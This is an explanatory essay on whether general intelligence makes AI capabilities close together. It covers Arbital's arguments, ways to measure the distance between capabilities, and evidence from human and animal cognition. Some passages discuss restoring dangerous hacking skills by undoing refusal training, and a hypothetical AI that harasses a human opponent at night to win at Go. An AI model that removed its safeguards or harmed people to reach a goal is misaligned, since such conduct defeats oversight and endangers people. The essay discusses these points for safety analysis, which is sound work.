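# Does general intelligence bring different AI capabilities close together?

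## What does it mean to ask whether AI capabilities lie close together?

Two artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities lie close together if a system that has one would need little further training to gain the other. For example, a system that writes software well might need almost no further training to break into other people's software, or it might need a great deal. The general question is whether an AI can be good at one thing without being close to good at another. This matters to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, because several proposals for safe AI rely on a system having one ability and lacking another.

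A capability here is something an AI system can do to a stated standard when given the task, such as translating a contract into French or proving a theorem, regardless of how the system does it. The practical distance from capability X to capability Y is the extra training, data, effort or time needed to turn a system that can do X into one that can do Y.

### The Arbital formulation

Much of the vocabulary comes from Arbital, a wiki that covered mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend). Its makers gave it up in 2017, according to LessWrong, the discussion forum that now hosts its articles. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017 and lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the writers. Yudkowsky appears to have written the treatment of general intelligence,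 because a shorter entry in nearly the same words, *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists him as editor and is dated February 2017.

Arbital's *Cognitive domain* defines a domain as a subject matter or class of problems that some algorithm or agent reasons about. A robotic car works in the domain of driving legally and safely through a city. Its route planner works in a much narrower domain, finding efficient paths through a network of points and connecting lines. Ideas within a domain are mainly relevant to one another. For example, facts about viruses are more relevant to other facts about viruses than to programming.

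General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well across a very wide range of domains, including ones that nothing prepared the learner for. Yudkowsky observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans have much more of this ability than chimpanzees do, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have it too. Yudkowsky's factual question is how much general intelligence shortens the practical distance between one capability and another.

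Suppose someone proposes to solve alignment by building an AI that knows how to do good things and does not know how to do bad ones. Yudkowsky compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red cars. Nobody knows in advance which roads a blue car will meet, so a system that can reliably drive any blue car must cope with an open-ended range of surfaces, junctions and traffic. Red cars present the same range, so the system could drive them too. This holds even though the two sets of cars are different objects that never make exactly the same journeys, and even if a specialised blue-car driver might be more efficient. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* adds that only an extra component, deliberately included to block red-car driving, could separate the two abilities. The distance between them would then be only the work of finding and removing that block.

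The opposite mistake is to hold that even noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which a short, ordinary program can play perfectly, needs an algorithm deep enough to do anything a human can. On that view, nobody could safely build a player without first solving all of alignment. Yudkowsky rebuts it with a harder game, Go. Some people had seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo achieved it and could do nothing except play Go.

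AlphaGo also shows the limits of a specialised system, because it looks for winning positions only among legal moves. A general AI with the same aim might work out that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when tired, and that it could tire the opponent by phoning at three in the morning. To form that plan, it would have to learn about people, sleep and telephones, and a gap in its knowledge of any of these would make the plan fail. Yudkowsky therefore describes general intelligence as the ability to model many domains and make plans that span them.

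Few real pairs of capabilities are as easy to judge as red and blue cars. Researchers are likelier to disagree, Arbital suggests, about whether an AI that designs cars well is close to designing aircraft, or whether the first AGI to design cars and their software better than any human would also be at least as good as humans at finding mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky lists four positions between the extremes that people have seriously held:

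- Good prediction requires a much smaller set of abilities than a general agent has, so an AI that only answers questions about what will happen would not be easy to convert into an agent.
- An AI that only draws up plans for humans to carry out solves less dangerous problems than a general agent does, and is not the near neighbour of a very dangerous one.
- If developers build superhuman AI only to assist people, with a human always involved in the work, the same technology will not immediately extend to autonomous systems far beyond human ability.
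- An AI can be, at a given moment, a superhumanly good engineer and still be poor at understanding human psychology.

All four put some distance between a useful system and a dangerous one, though the last makes a weaker claim than the others. It concerns only what the engineer knows now, and would still be true if the engineer could learn psychology in an afternoon.

### Two beliefs behind the disagreement

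Yudkowsky traces much of the dispute to two underlying beliefs. One is about how far the interesting problems in different domains break down into the same kinds of subproblem. Yudkowsky gives the example of commanding a ship, working at a forge and fighting with a spear. Someone who knows a little neuroscience can see that all three involve chaining small practised actions and correcting movements while making them, though an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between them. If a person's brain gets better at those shared parts, the person gets better at all three.

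Yudkowsky also argues from this that people should expect different tasks to look even more alike in future, and should adjust their opinion now instead of waiting. His reasons are that learning how brains work has already made the tasks look more alike, and that there is plainly more to learn. He cautions that arguments about why people hold a belief are no substitute for evidence about the world. The argument also assumes that future discoveries will point the same way as past ones, but a closer look at a brain or a neural network could just as well reveal specialised machinery where researchers had assumed a common method.

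The other belief is about whether general intelligence is a good or natural way to engineer a solution to a given problem, compared with an algorithm made for the purpose. Humans use general intelligence on nearly everything, but Arbital allows that this may only be because we have no other tool. If so, the efficient way to build a superhuman engineer might be a specialised design that is nowhere near able to prove a theorem. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong essay, supports this doubt with the history of the field, in which narrow methods succeeded at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and car navigation while general intelligence made very little progress. That history stops before the arrival of general-purpose language models, so it is no longer enough to support the conclusion by itself, but whether general or specialised designs are more efficient remains an open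 question.

Yudkowsky qualifies the second belief by saying that a specialised algorithm counts against the importance of general intelligence only if a general intelligence could not develop the same algorithm with a reasonable amount of computing and data. Chess programs, for example, play much better than people, but people wrote them. An AI that could write whatever specialised tool it lacked would be close to many capabilities it did not yet have.

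One of these beliefs can be true without the other. Multiplication is used throughout mathematics, but being able to multiply brings a calculator no closer to finding a proof. Shared subproblems bring capabilities together only in a system that solves them with a method it can reuse elsewhere. People who accept both beliefs will tend to expect competence in one domain to lie close to competence in another, though only within limits, as noughts and crosses shows.

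### What general intelligence does not imply

General intelligence is different from human-level performance. The two are easily confused because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, but evolution also equipped people to run, throw stones and outwit one another. A mind without that equipment might be weaker than a human overall and still be able to learn a huge variety of subjects. Generality also comes in degrees. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, gives as the standard example of a narrow system Deep Blue, a chess computer that could not apply its ability to any unrelated problem. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue with a later variant of the first algorithm to master Go. The variant could not fetch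 milk, but it was more general than Deep Blue because it broke records at chess and also did well at Atari video games.

The same page offers a test: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." It illustrates this with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the turnings to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps lay out the streets of another town. The page also acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of universal intelligence in 2007, but there is still no agreed way to count environments and challenges and so measure how much more general one real system is than another.

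IQ is a separate concept. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Patrick Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, uses the modern name for this pattern, the positive manifold, which means that scores on any pair of cognitive tests correlate positively. Spearman inferred a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. This factor describes how people differ from one another, whereas Yudkowsky wants to know what people have in common that chimpanzees lack. He compares this to designing the first aeroplane, where the designer should ask how birds stay up at all and has little use for a "Fly-Q" that ranks pigeons by how well they fly.

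General intelligence also does not mean the ability to solve every problem. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short scrambled code that is easy to compute but, if the function is well designed, practically impossible to reverse. If someone hashes a long random string and then discards the string, no mind that fits in the physical universe could recover it, though a trivial program with the string stored inside it could print it at once. Yudkowsky argues that such unsolvable problems do not explain away the fact that humans can learn a much wider range of things than other animals can. He therefore rejects the inference some people might draw, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only a long list of problems that different systems can or cannot solve.

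Finally, someone can believe in general intelligence without expecting explosive growth in AI. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* defines an intelligence explosion as a machine getting fast, consistent returns, over an extended period, from work on improving its own cognitive powers. An AI might far surpass humans without an explosion or any deeper method, just by running much faster on many computers. An explosion also might not require general intelligence, since an AI with great skill at programming might improve explosively by writing itself one specialised ability after another, even if those abilities had no underlying parts in common. In practice the two beliefs tend to go together, because if many domains share subproblems, an improvement to one of the shared parts helps in all of them, which raises the expected return on self-improvement.

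### Why safety policy depends on the answer

A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. If that skill lies far from ordinary programming, a developer can train a good programmer without it and release the result with some confidence. If it lies close, a user, a thief or the system itself could restore it with modest effort. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, takes the pessimistic view that nobody could remove an AGI's ability to deceive and plot while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology, any more than they could build one that drives red cars but not blue ones. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, because it is far from obvious that nanotechnology and deceit share their subproblems as driving red cars and driving blue cars do. Regulators can use a test for one dangerous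 capability to judge others only if the capabilities tend to arrive together, and they have only the time between the arrival of a useful ability and a harmful one to prepare.

### How developers make and test a language model

The strongest general AI systems today are built around large language models, neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. These models learn their abilities through training, rather than having developers program them in one at a time. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text and computer code, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment more likely. The same network has to predict chemistry textbooks, programs and court transcripts, which all require different knowledge.

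Post-training then shapes the model for use. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and on judgements by people or other models about which of its replies are better. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This is simplest where a computer can do the scoring, for example by running tests on a program the model has written. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Outsiders with access to the model can do it too, so a hospital might fine-tune one on clinical notes, or a criminal on malicious code.

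We can use these stages to describe how large the "short step" between X and Y is. A model that does X may need only the right prompt to do Y. It may instead need a few hundred examples and an evening of fine-tuning, a long course of reinforcement learning, or another round of pretraining on data its developers don't have.

Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, to measure and compare what AI systems can do. One benchmark might contain competition mathematics questions with known answers, and another might contain bugs in real software, where a fix counts if the program then passes its tests. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data and it is recalling the answers. It may score poorly only because the testers gave it bad instructions or withheld tools it needed. Benchmarks also measure only what a system can do when it is tested,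 while the practical distance between capabilities depends partly on what the system could learn to do next.

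## How could the distance between two capabilities be measured?

Researchers can estimate the practical distance from a capability X to a capability Y in four indirect ways. They can measure how much more training a system that does X needs before it also does Y, or look at how long after X the field achieved Y. They can also check whether systems that score well on X tend to score well on Y, or remove Y from a system and measure how much of X is lost. These measures can disagree about the same pair of capabilities because each also depends on something other than distance.

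### Training cost

Training cost is the nearest of the four to what people mean by a short step. Let C(Y) be the cost of training a system from scratch until it does Y to a fixed standard, and let C(Y given X) be the further cost for a system that already does X. Then:

closeness from X to Y = 1 − C(Y given X) / C(Y)

Suppose a system needs 1,000 units of computing to learn to write database queries from scratch, while a system that already programs well needs only 50. The closeness from programming to queries is then 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95. For any two capabilities X and Y, a closeness of 1 from X to Y means that a system that has learned X needs no more computing to learn Y, and 0 means that X doesn't help. The value can be negative if learning X makes Y take more computing to learn, because the system first has to unlearn habits it got from X.

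The distance in the reverse direction can be much larger. If programming takes 2,000 units to learn from scratch, and a system that only writes queries still needs 1,500 to learn it, the closeness in that direction is 1 − 1,500/2,000, or 0.25. The distance between two capabilities can therefore depend on the direction. For safety, the direction that usually matters is from the useful capability to the dangerous one.

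The ratio doesn't show how much is needed to get from X to Y. At a closeness of 0.95, a capability that takes 1,000 units to build from scratch is 50 units away, but one that takes a million is 50,000 units away. A criminal with 1,000 units could reach only the first, so anyone worried about misuse needs to know C(Y given X) itself.

For language models, the measured closeness of two capabilities depends heavily on whether pretraining is counted. Suppose pretraining takes 10,000 units of training, and fine-tuning the pretrained model to do Y takes another 100, or only 90 if the model has already been fine-tuned to do X. Counted from scratch, the closeness is 1 − 90/10,100, or about 0.99. Counted from the pretrained model, it is 1 − 90/100, or 0.1. The higher figure measures how near Y is for someone who already has the model that does X, and the lower one measures how much learning X contributed.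 Arbital's definition of a distinct domain allows for a starting point like the pretrained model, because it assumes a background of methods and knowledge that the reasoner can use on any subject.

A measured distance is also only the shortest anyone has found so far. A better training recipe, or just a better prompt, could later reduce it without any change in the system.

### Measuring distance between image tasks

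The best-known experiment of this kind is *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018), which mapped 26 computer vision tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth and recognising types of scene. The researchers collected 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings and labelled every image with an answer for every task, so that differences between images could not be mistaken for differences between tasks.

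They then trained a separate network for each task. To test transfer from depth to edges, for example, they froze the part of the depth network that turns an image into an internal description, and trained a small add-on to find the edges from that description. The add-ons were trained on 8 to 120 times less data than the full networks. If an add-on did well, the original network already held most of what the new task needed, in an easily extracted form. Zamir and colleagues compared results at a fixed training budget, whereas the closeness formula compares the budgets needed to reach a fixed result.

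Transfer worked better from surface directions to depth than from depth to surface directions. This was surprising because the direction a surface faces follows mathematically from how its depth changes. The researchers also used the map to choose which tasks to train fully and which to reach by transfer. This cut the labelled data needed for a set of ten tasks by about two thirds, with nearly the same performance.

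Errors in estimating depth and in recognising scenes have no common unit, so for each target task, Zamir and colleagues ranked the starting networks by how often one beat another on the same test images. Changing the networks' design or the amount of data barely affected the rankings, although the researchers caution that the results are, in principle, specific to the models and data they used. The work took about 3,000 transfers and 47,886 hours on graphics processors, or more than five years on a single one. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes later methods that only compare the internal features of networks trained on single tasks. These methods are orders of magnitude faster, but they predict transfer rather than measure it.

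Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, wanted a definition that would explain such results. They started from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Let p₁ be a solution to task 1 that captures the pattern in the data without memorising individual cases, and let p₂ be such a solution to task 2. The distance from task 1 to task 2 is

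d(1 → 2) = max over p₁ of min over p₂ of K(p₂ given p₁)

where K(p₂ given p₁) is the length of the shortest program that turns p₁ into p₂. The maximum and minimum are there because a task can have several good solutions: for the tasks to count as close, every good solution to task 1 must lie near some good solution to task 2. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) puts the same idea in words, as the additional structure a learner needs for the second task once it has solved the first.

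Kolmogorov complexity is hard to use in practice, so Achille and colleagues also gave a version of the distance for neural networks. It is the information a network's adjustable numbers must hold to do both tasks, minus the information they must hold to do the first alone. When they estimated this for common image collections, going from a complex task to a simple one was always easier than the reverse. For example, learning to sort photographs into 100 categories was better preparation for reading handwritten digits than learning to read digits was for sorting the photographs.

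This distance is a lower limit on the difficulty of transfer, which can be far greater. The paper cites an experiment that used a set of images and slightly blurred copies of them. The two tasks are almost identical by any ordinary standard, yet a network trained on the blurred images could not be fine-tuned to handle the sharp ones. Training changes a network in small steps, and after the early training, no series of small improvements led to a good solution. Two capabilities can therefore have nearly everything in common and still be far apart for a particular system because of how it was trained.

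### Distance that a designer adds

Arbital calls two domains naturally close if the simplest, fastest or easiest-to-discover way of handling one also works for the other. Developers can also add distance on purpose by blocking a specific capability, such as driving red cars.

Suppose that a model which programs well would need another 50 units of training to break into computers, and that its developer trains it to refuse such requests. If undoing the refusals takes 30 units, the total training needed rises from 50 to 80. If training from scratch would take 1,000 units, closeness falls only from 0.95 to 0.92, even though the model may fail every hacking test until someone removes the refusals. The distance that such a barrier can add is also limited, because nobody needs to remove it if they can get an equally capable model without it.

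Natural distance is hard to establish because it depends on what a straightforward design would do, and researchers can experiment only on designs that someone has built. Arbital acknowledges that, beyond easy cases like the cars, any claim about which domains are close depends on a theory of how minds work.

### Lag, correlation and removal

The lag between two capabilities is the easiest measure to obtain, since it needs only the dates when AI reached a given standard in each. Regulators can also use it to judge how long they have to prepare. But it depends heavily on where developers put their effort. If customers pay for software and not for contracts, AI may write good programs two years before it drafts good contracts, even if a week of fine-tuning would have closed the gap at any point. Conversely, a company that trains one model on chemistry and poetry may reach the standard for both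 on the same day, even if training on one didn't help with the other.

Researchers could measure distance by correlating the existing scores of many systems on many tests. If systems that are good at chemistry are also good at programming, the two capabilities may share an underlying skill, or they may only share a cause. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, and models built with more computing power may similarly improve at unrelated subjects together. Correlation is also symmetric, so it cannot show that the step from X to Y is shorter than the step from Y to X.

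The result also depends on which tests and systems are included. The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation team, objects that studies of this kind use too few and too similar benchmarks to represent the whole range of cognitive tasks. If most of the tests are mathematics and reasoning, a single factor that explains their results may explain little about performance on other tasks. The team prefers to define a set of basic capabilities in advance rather than derive them from the correlations.

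Researchers can test whether capability X relies on capability Y by removing Y and measuring X again. To remove Y, they use unlearning, further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge. If the model can still do X, then X doesn't rely on Y, but this doesn't show whether the model can do Y without X. Arbital counts two domains as separate if a learner can master at least one of them without the other, but the one that can be mastered alone may not be the one a safe design needs. For example, accountancy depends on arithmetic, but not the other way round.

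If X gets worse after Y is removed, the removal method may be to blame, since an imprecise method can damage parts of the network that Y never used. Y may also only appear to be gone. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) reviews studies in which models seemed to forget material but recovered it after a little fine-tuning, or worked it out from related facts that had not been removed. Researchers therefore need to measure how much training it takes to bring Y back.

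### Why score points are a poor unit

A benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, so comparing scores does not show how far apart two capabilities are. If a model scores 80% in programming and 40% in biology, it is not necessarily half as advanced in biology, because easier or harder questions could have produced almost any biology score.

A chart of progress needs a vertical axis on which one step always means the same amount, as one degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, and full marks seldom mean mastery. In between, a small rise in score could reflect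 a large or small gain in ability.

Lewis applies the same argument to more sophisticated measures. One is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If doublings measured it, the gain would be about 1.3 doublings, which sounds much more ordinary. The data don't determine which scale is right. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have a similar weakness, because the spacing between models depends on how statisticians assume scores rise with ability.

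A model that scores higher on a reasonable test is probably better at the thing tested. People can sometimes rank the gaps in ability as well, just as they can see that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. The sizes of the gaps are meaningful when the test is the thing people care about, as with running speed or winning at chess, but that is rare. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the same forum, recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side to show how much models have improved.

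This favours measuring distance by the computing time and training examples needed, or by the lag in months, since these are real quantities and a benchmark only has to show whether a system has passed a fixed standard. Someone still has to choose that standard. "Expert level" may demand very different things in virology and in programming, and changing the standard in either field will change both the resources needed and the lag.

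### Withholding a whole science

All four measures use systems that have usually been trained on both X and Y, so it is hard to tell how much the general ability contributed and how much the system had read. A test proposed in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* would separate the two. The post, by Thane Ruthenis, treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. A commenter who disagreed suggested that people with this view should want a test for it. Developers would remove from the training data everything about a scientific field, such as complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computing problems require. They would then give the trained system the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it could invent the field itself.

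If the system succeeded, it would have reached Y without any training on Y, which would be about the strongest evidence possible that general intelligence can close a distance. The training data would have to be filtered thoroughly, though, because ideas from complexity theory also appear in cryptography textbooks and lecture notes on algorithms. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might lack general ability or might just not have enough of it. Few people could invent complexity theory alone, but we don't conclude that the rest lack general intelligence.

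Ruthenis thought such tests worth pursuing but saw a related problem with one version, in which developers train an AI on everything known up to a certain year and ask it to make the discoveries of the following years. If the gap between the cutoff and the discoveries is short, most of the work for each discovery may already be in the training data. A model that has read all of physics and biology could combine an idea from each, where a human biologist would have had to work out the physics independently. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, only a genius could pass, and Ruthenis would regard an AI that capable as already a threat to human survival. A suitable gap may exist in between, but Ruthenis doubted that anyone would know how to find it.

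As of late 2026, nobody appears to have run the full test, but several groups have tried or proposed smaller ones. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask models to solve them. This makes recall harder but doesn't change the training data, so a model may still recognise the answer despite the new wording. Yang proposes making a model unlearn a result and everything that leads to it, including paraphrases and intermediate steps, then asking it to derive the result again from permitted starting points. A computer would check the new proof or program. Yang reports no experiments.

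Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* Retraining a model without the relevant material would have cost too much, so they used unlearning to suppress 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, in three small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters each. They then gave the models programming problems that each called for the missing algorithm, with a time limit to rule out slower methods. The models could run code and try again after a failure.

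Without hints, none of the three models recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. The models often recovered simple ones, and the largest model recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88% of attempts. None recovered Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers quickly, which relies on a much less obvious trick. But when given a step-by-step explanation in words, the largest model wrote a working version of Strassen's method in 88% of attempts. Its average across all 20 algorithms rose from 35% without hints to 73% with full explanations. After unlearning, the model was evidently still able to write the programs but mostly lacked the ideas behind them.

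Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, since unlearning may leave traces that help. But the rates could also be too low. When the researchers left a model's knowledge intact and only stopped it from writing an algorithm's name, recovery still fell by 19 to 39%. They take this as a sign that the models rely on memorised material, but it also suggests that interfering with recall can make a model fail at things it still knows how to do. The experiment withheld one algorithm at a time and left the surrounding subject in place, so the task was easier than rebuilding a science. The models were also far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what those systems could reinvent.

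Another approach is to train a model only on old text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford announced such a model, talkie, in April 2026. According to *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1931. Researchers don't need to remove knowledge of complexity theory from such a model, provided that no later text has slipped in, because the field did not exist when its sources were written. If the model failed to invent the field, the cause might still be its small size or how little the surviving text of the period teaches about mathematics. Training a model of the same size on modern text would help to separate these explanations by showing whether a model that small can handle complexity theory after reading about it.

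## What do human and animal minds show?

Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, so the case that it brings capabilities close together starts by comparing people with their nearest relatives. Yudkowsky's argument has three premises:

1. Humans far outdo chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks, including shipbuilding, number theory and landing probes on Mars.
2. Evolution did not prepare humans for most of these tasks individually. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they could prove theorems.
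3. If the tasks had no mental work in common, one species would have no reason to be better at all of them at once.

The conclusion is that the tasks require some of the same mental work, or at least that humans use some of the same mental work to do them. The close kinship between humans and chimpanzees supports the third premise. They share about 95% of their DNA, and their lines separated only about six million years ago. Evolution had little time to build thousands of unrelated talents, so a smaller number of widely useful changes is more likely.

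The argument applies only to "the human way of doing them". A person plays chess with the same brain that handles law and cookery, but Deep Blue used a method that was good for nothing else. The argument therefore shows that many capabilities are close together in at least one kind of mind, but other systems with some of those capabilities may be built quite differently.

### Brains or accumulated culture

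The first premise compares a chimpanzee with a civilisation, because no individual human has landed a probe on Mars. Some anthropologists think civilisation explains most of the difference. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that people can live in almost every habitat on land because they learn from one another, and that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of them.

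Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. The crew had a large library and carried three years' food. When the food ran short they abandoned their ships, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik people had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He survived after learning from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

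A group can also lose knowledge without its members becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older members of the isolated Polar Inuit of Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them. They went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that culture also makes individuals better at solving problems. Children who have learned fractions and algebra can answer questions that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not have answered. In an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, people learned from the previous "generation" of participants how to tie climbing knots or edit images. By the last generation, the worst performer in the groups with more teachers was better than the best performer in the groups with fewer.

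Culture explains where the knowledge comes from, but a person still has to be able to learn it. Amundsen learned within two winters what the Netsilik had built up over centuries, and no chimpanzee could have done the same. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people make virtual artefacts on a computer and found support for both explanations. Reasoning ability played an important part in innovation, but groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time.

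The abilities to learn from others and to learn alone may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that frequent chances to learn from others favour brains that are also good at learning alone.

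Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, takes the cultural explanation further, arguing that cultural evolution shaped even imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. On this view, people still inherit a "genetic starter kit" that helps with foraging, tool use and language. *The cultural evolution of teaching* says the kit includes greater social tolerance, more attention to other people, and expanded capacities for associative learning (linking events that go together) and for controlling one's own thoughts and actions. Sperber (2019), in a commentary on Heyes's work, notes that Heyes regards associative learning as an evolved capacity that works across domains.

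There is some evidence against a single learning mechanism. *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* reports that people's brain activity differed depending on whether they had learned a sequence of actions from a human hand or from text, even though they then performed matching actions. However, the difference could have several causes.

On the cultural account, then, different capabilities still share mental work, but much of that work may be learning from others. How far apart capabilities are in practice also depends on what help is available. Amundsen's crew had the same kind of brain as Franklin's, but it also had teachers. An AI trained on a large share of what people have written is more like Amundsen's crew, at least in subjects people have written about.

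### What other species add

Humans are only one species, and they differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, upbringing and much else. One case cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orang-utans and children aged two and a half. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems but much better than both apes on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support a general advantage in intelligence. But *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable with the apes' on these tests. The tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability,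 and toddlers have barely started the learning that separates adult humans from chimpanzees.

Humans have a broad advantage over chimpanzees, but not a universal one. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which ten digits flash briefly on a screen, and a chimpanzee often recalls their order better than people do. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the chimpanzee was trained.

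Evidence from many species gives Yudkowsky more support. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews studies of wild birds and primates in which innovation, tool use and social learning all correlate with larger size in certain brain regions. Bird and primate brains grew larger independently, so these abilities don't rise together only in the human line. But *Animal and human innovation* acknowledges that researchers dispute whether larger brains mean better thinking. The three abilities are also closely related, since an animal that invents a tool counts as both an innovator and a tool user. The studies therefore offer modest support for a link between domains as different as engineering and psychology.

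### The general factor in human test scores

Spearman inferred the general factor from correlations between test scores. For example, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A general score calculated from all the tests correlated with French at 0.88. In the simplest model, each test score is a mixture of one general ability, called g, and something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with g. English would therefore correlate with g at about 0.76, because 0.88 × 0.76 is about 0.67.

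The model fits, but this does not show that g is a real ability that people have. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes summary numbers that represent a cause, such as the temperature behind a set of thermometer readings, from those that only summarise, such as an economic index. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what g is or where it comes from, and several theories explain the correlations without it.

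According to the sampling theory that Godfrey Thomson first proposed in 1916, every test draws on many small mental components, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose a mind has 100 independent components and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no component contributes to every test. Critics object that some very narrow tests also correlate strongly with g, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the evidence for these objections is.

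Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) develops Thomson's idea. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, each test item needs several processes, some general and some specific to a domain, but no single process is needed for every item. The general processes, such as controlling attention, are used more often than the specific ones. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes them as a bottleneck. For example, someone who cannot keep track of the parts of a puzzle may fail it despite excellent spatial skills.

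In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues introduced in 2006, abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. The model borrows an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level in ability i, aᵢ is how fast that ability grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

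xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

Suppose two people have the same vocabulary limit of 6 but reasoning limits of 10 and 14, and each ability adds 20% of its level to the other. The first person's vocabulary ends up at about 8.3 and the second's at about 9.2. Across many people, vocabulary and reasoning will therefore correlate even if their limits are unrelated.

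Van der Maas and colleagues showed that a mutualism model with equal interactions predicts the same correlations as a model with a single general ability that affects all tests equally. Researchers cannot distinguish the two models using scores from a single date, so they have looked at how abilities change over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Neither study trained one ability to see whether the other improved, so something else, such as better teaching, might explain part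 of the pattern. Henrich and Muthukrishna suggest that culture contributes too, because modern societies cultivate abstract problem-solving, working memory and pattern recognition together.

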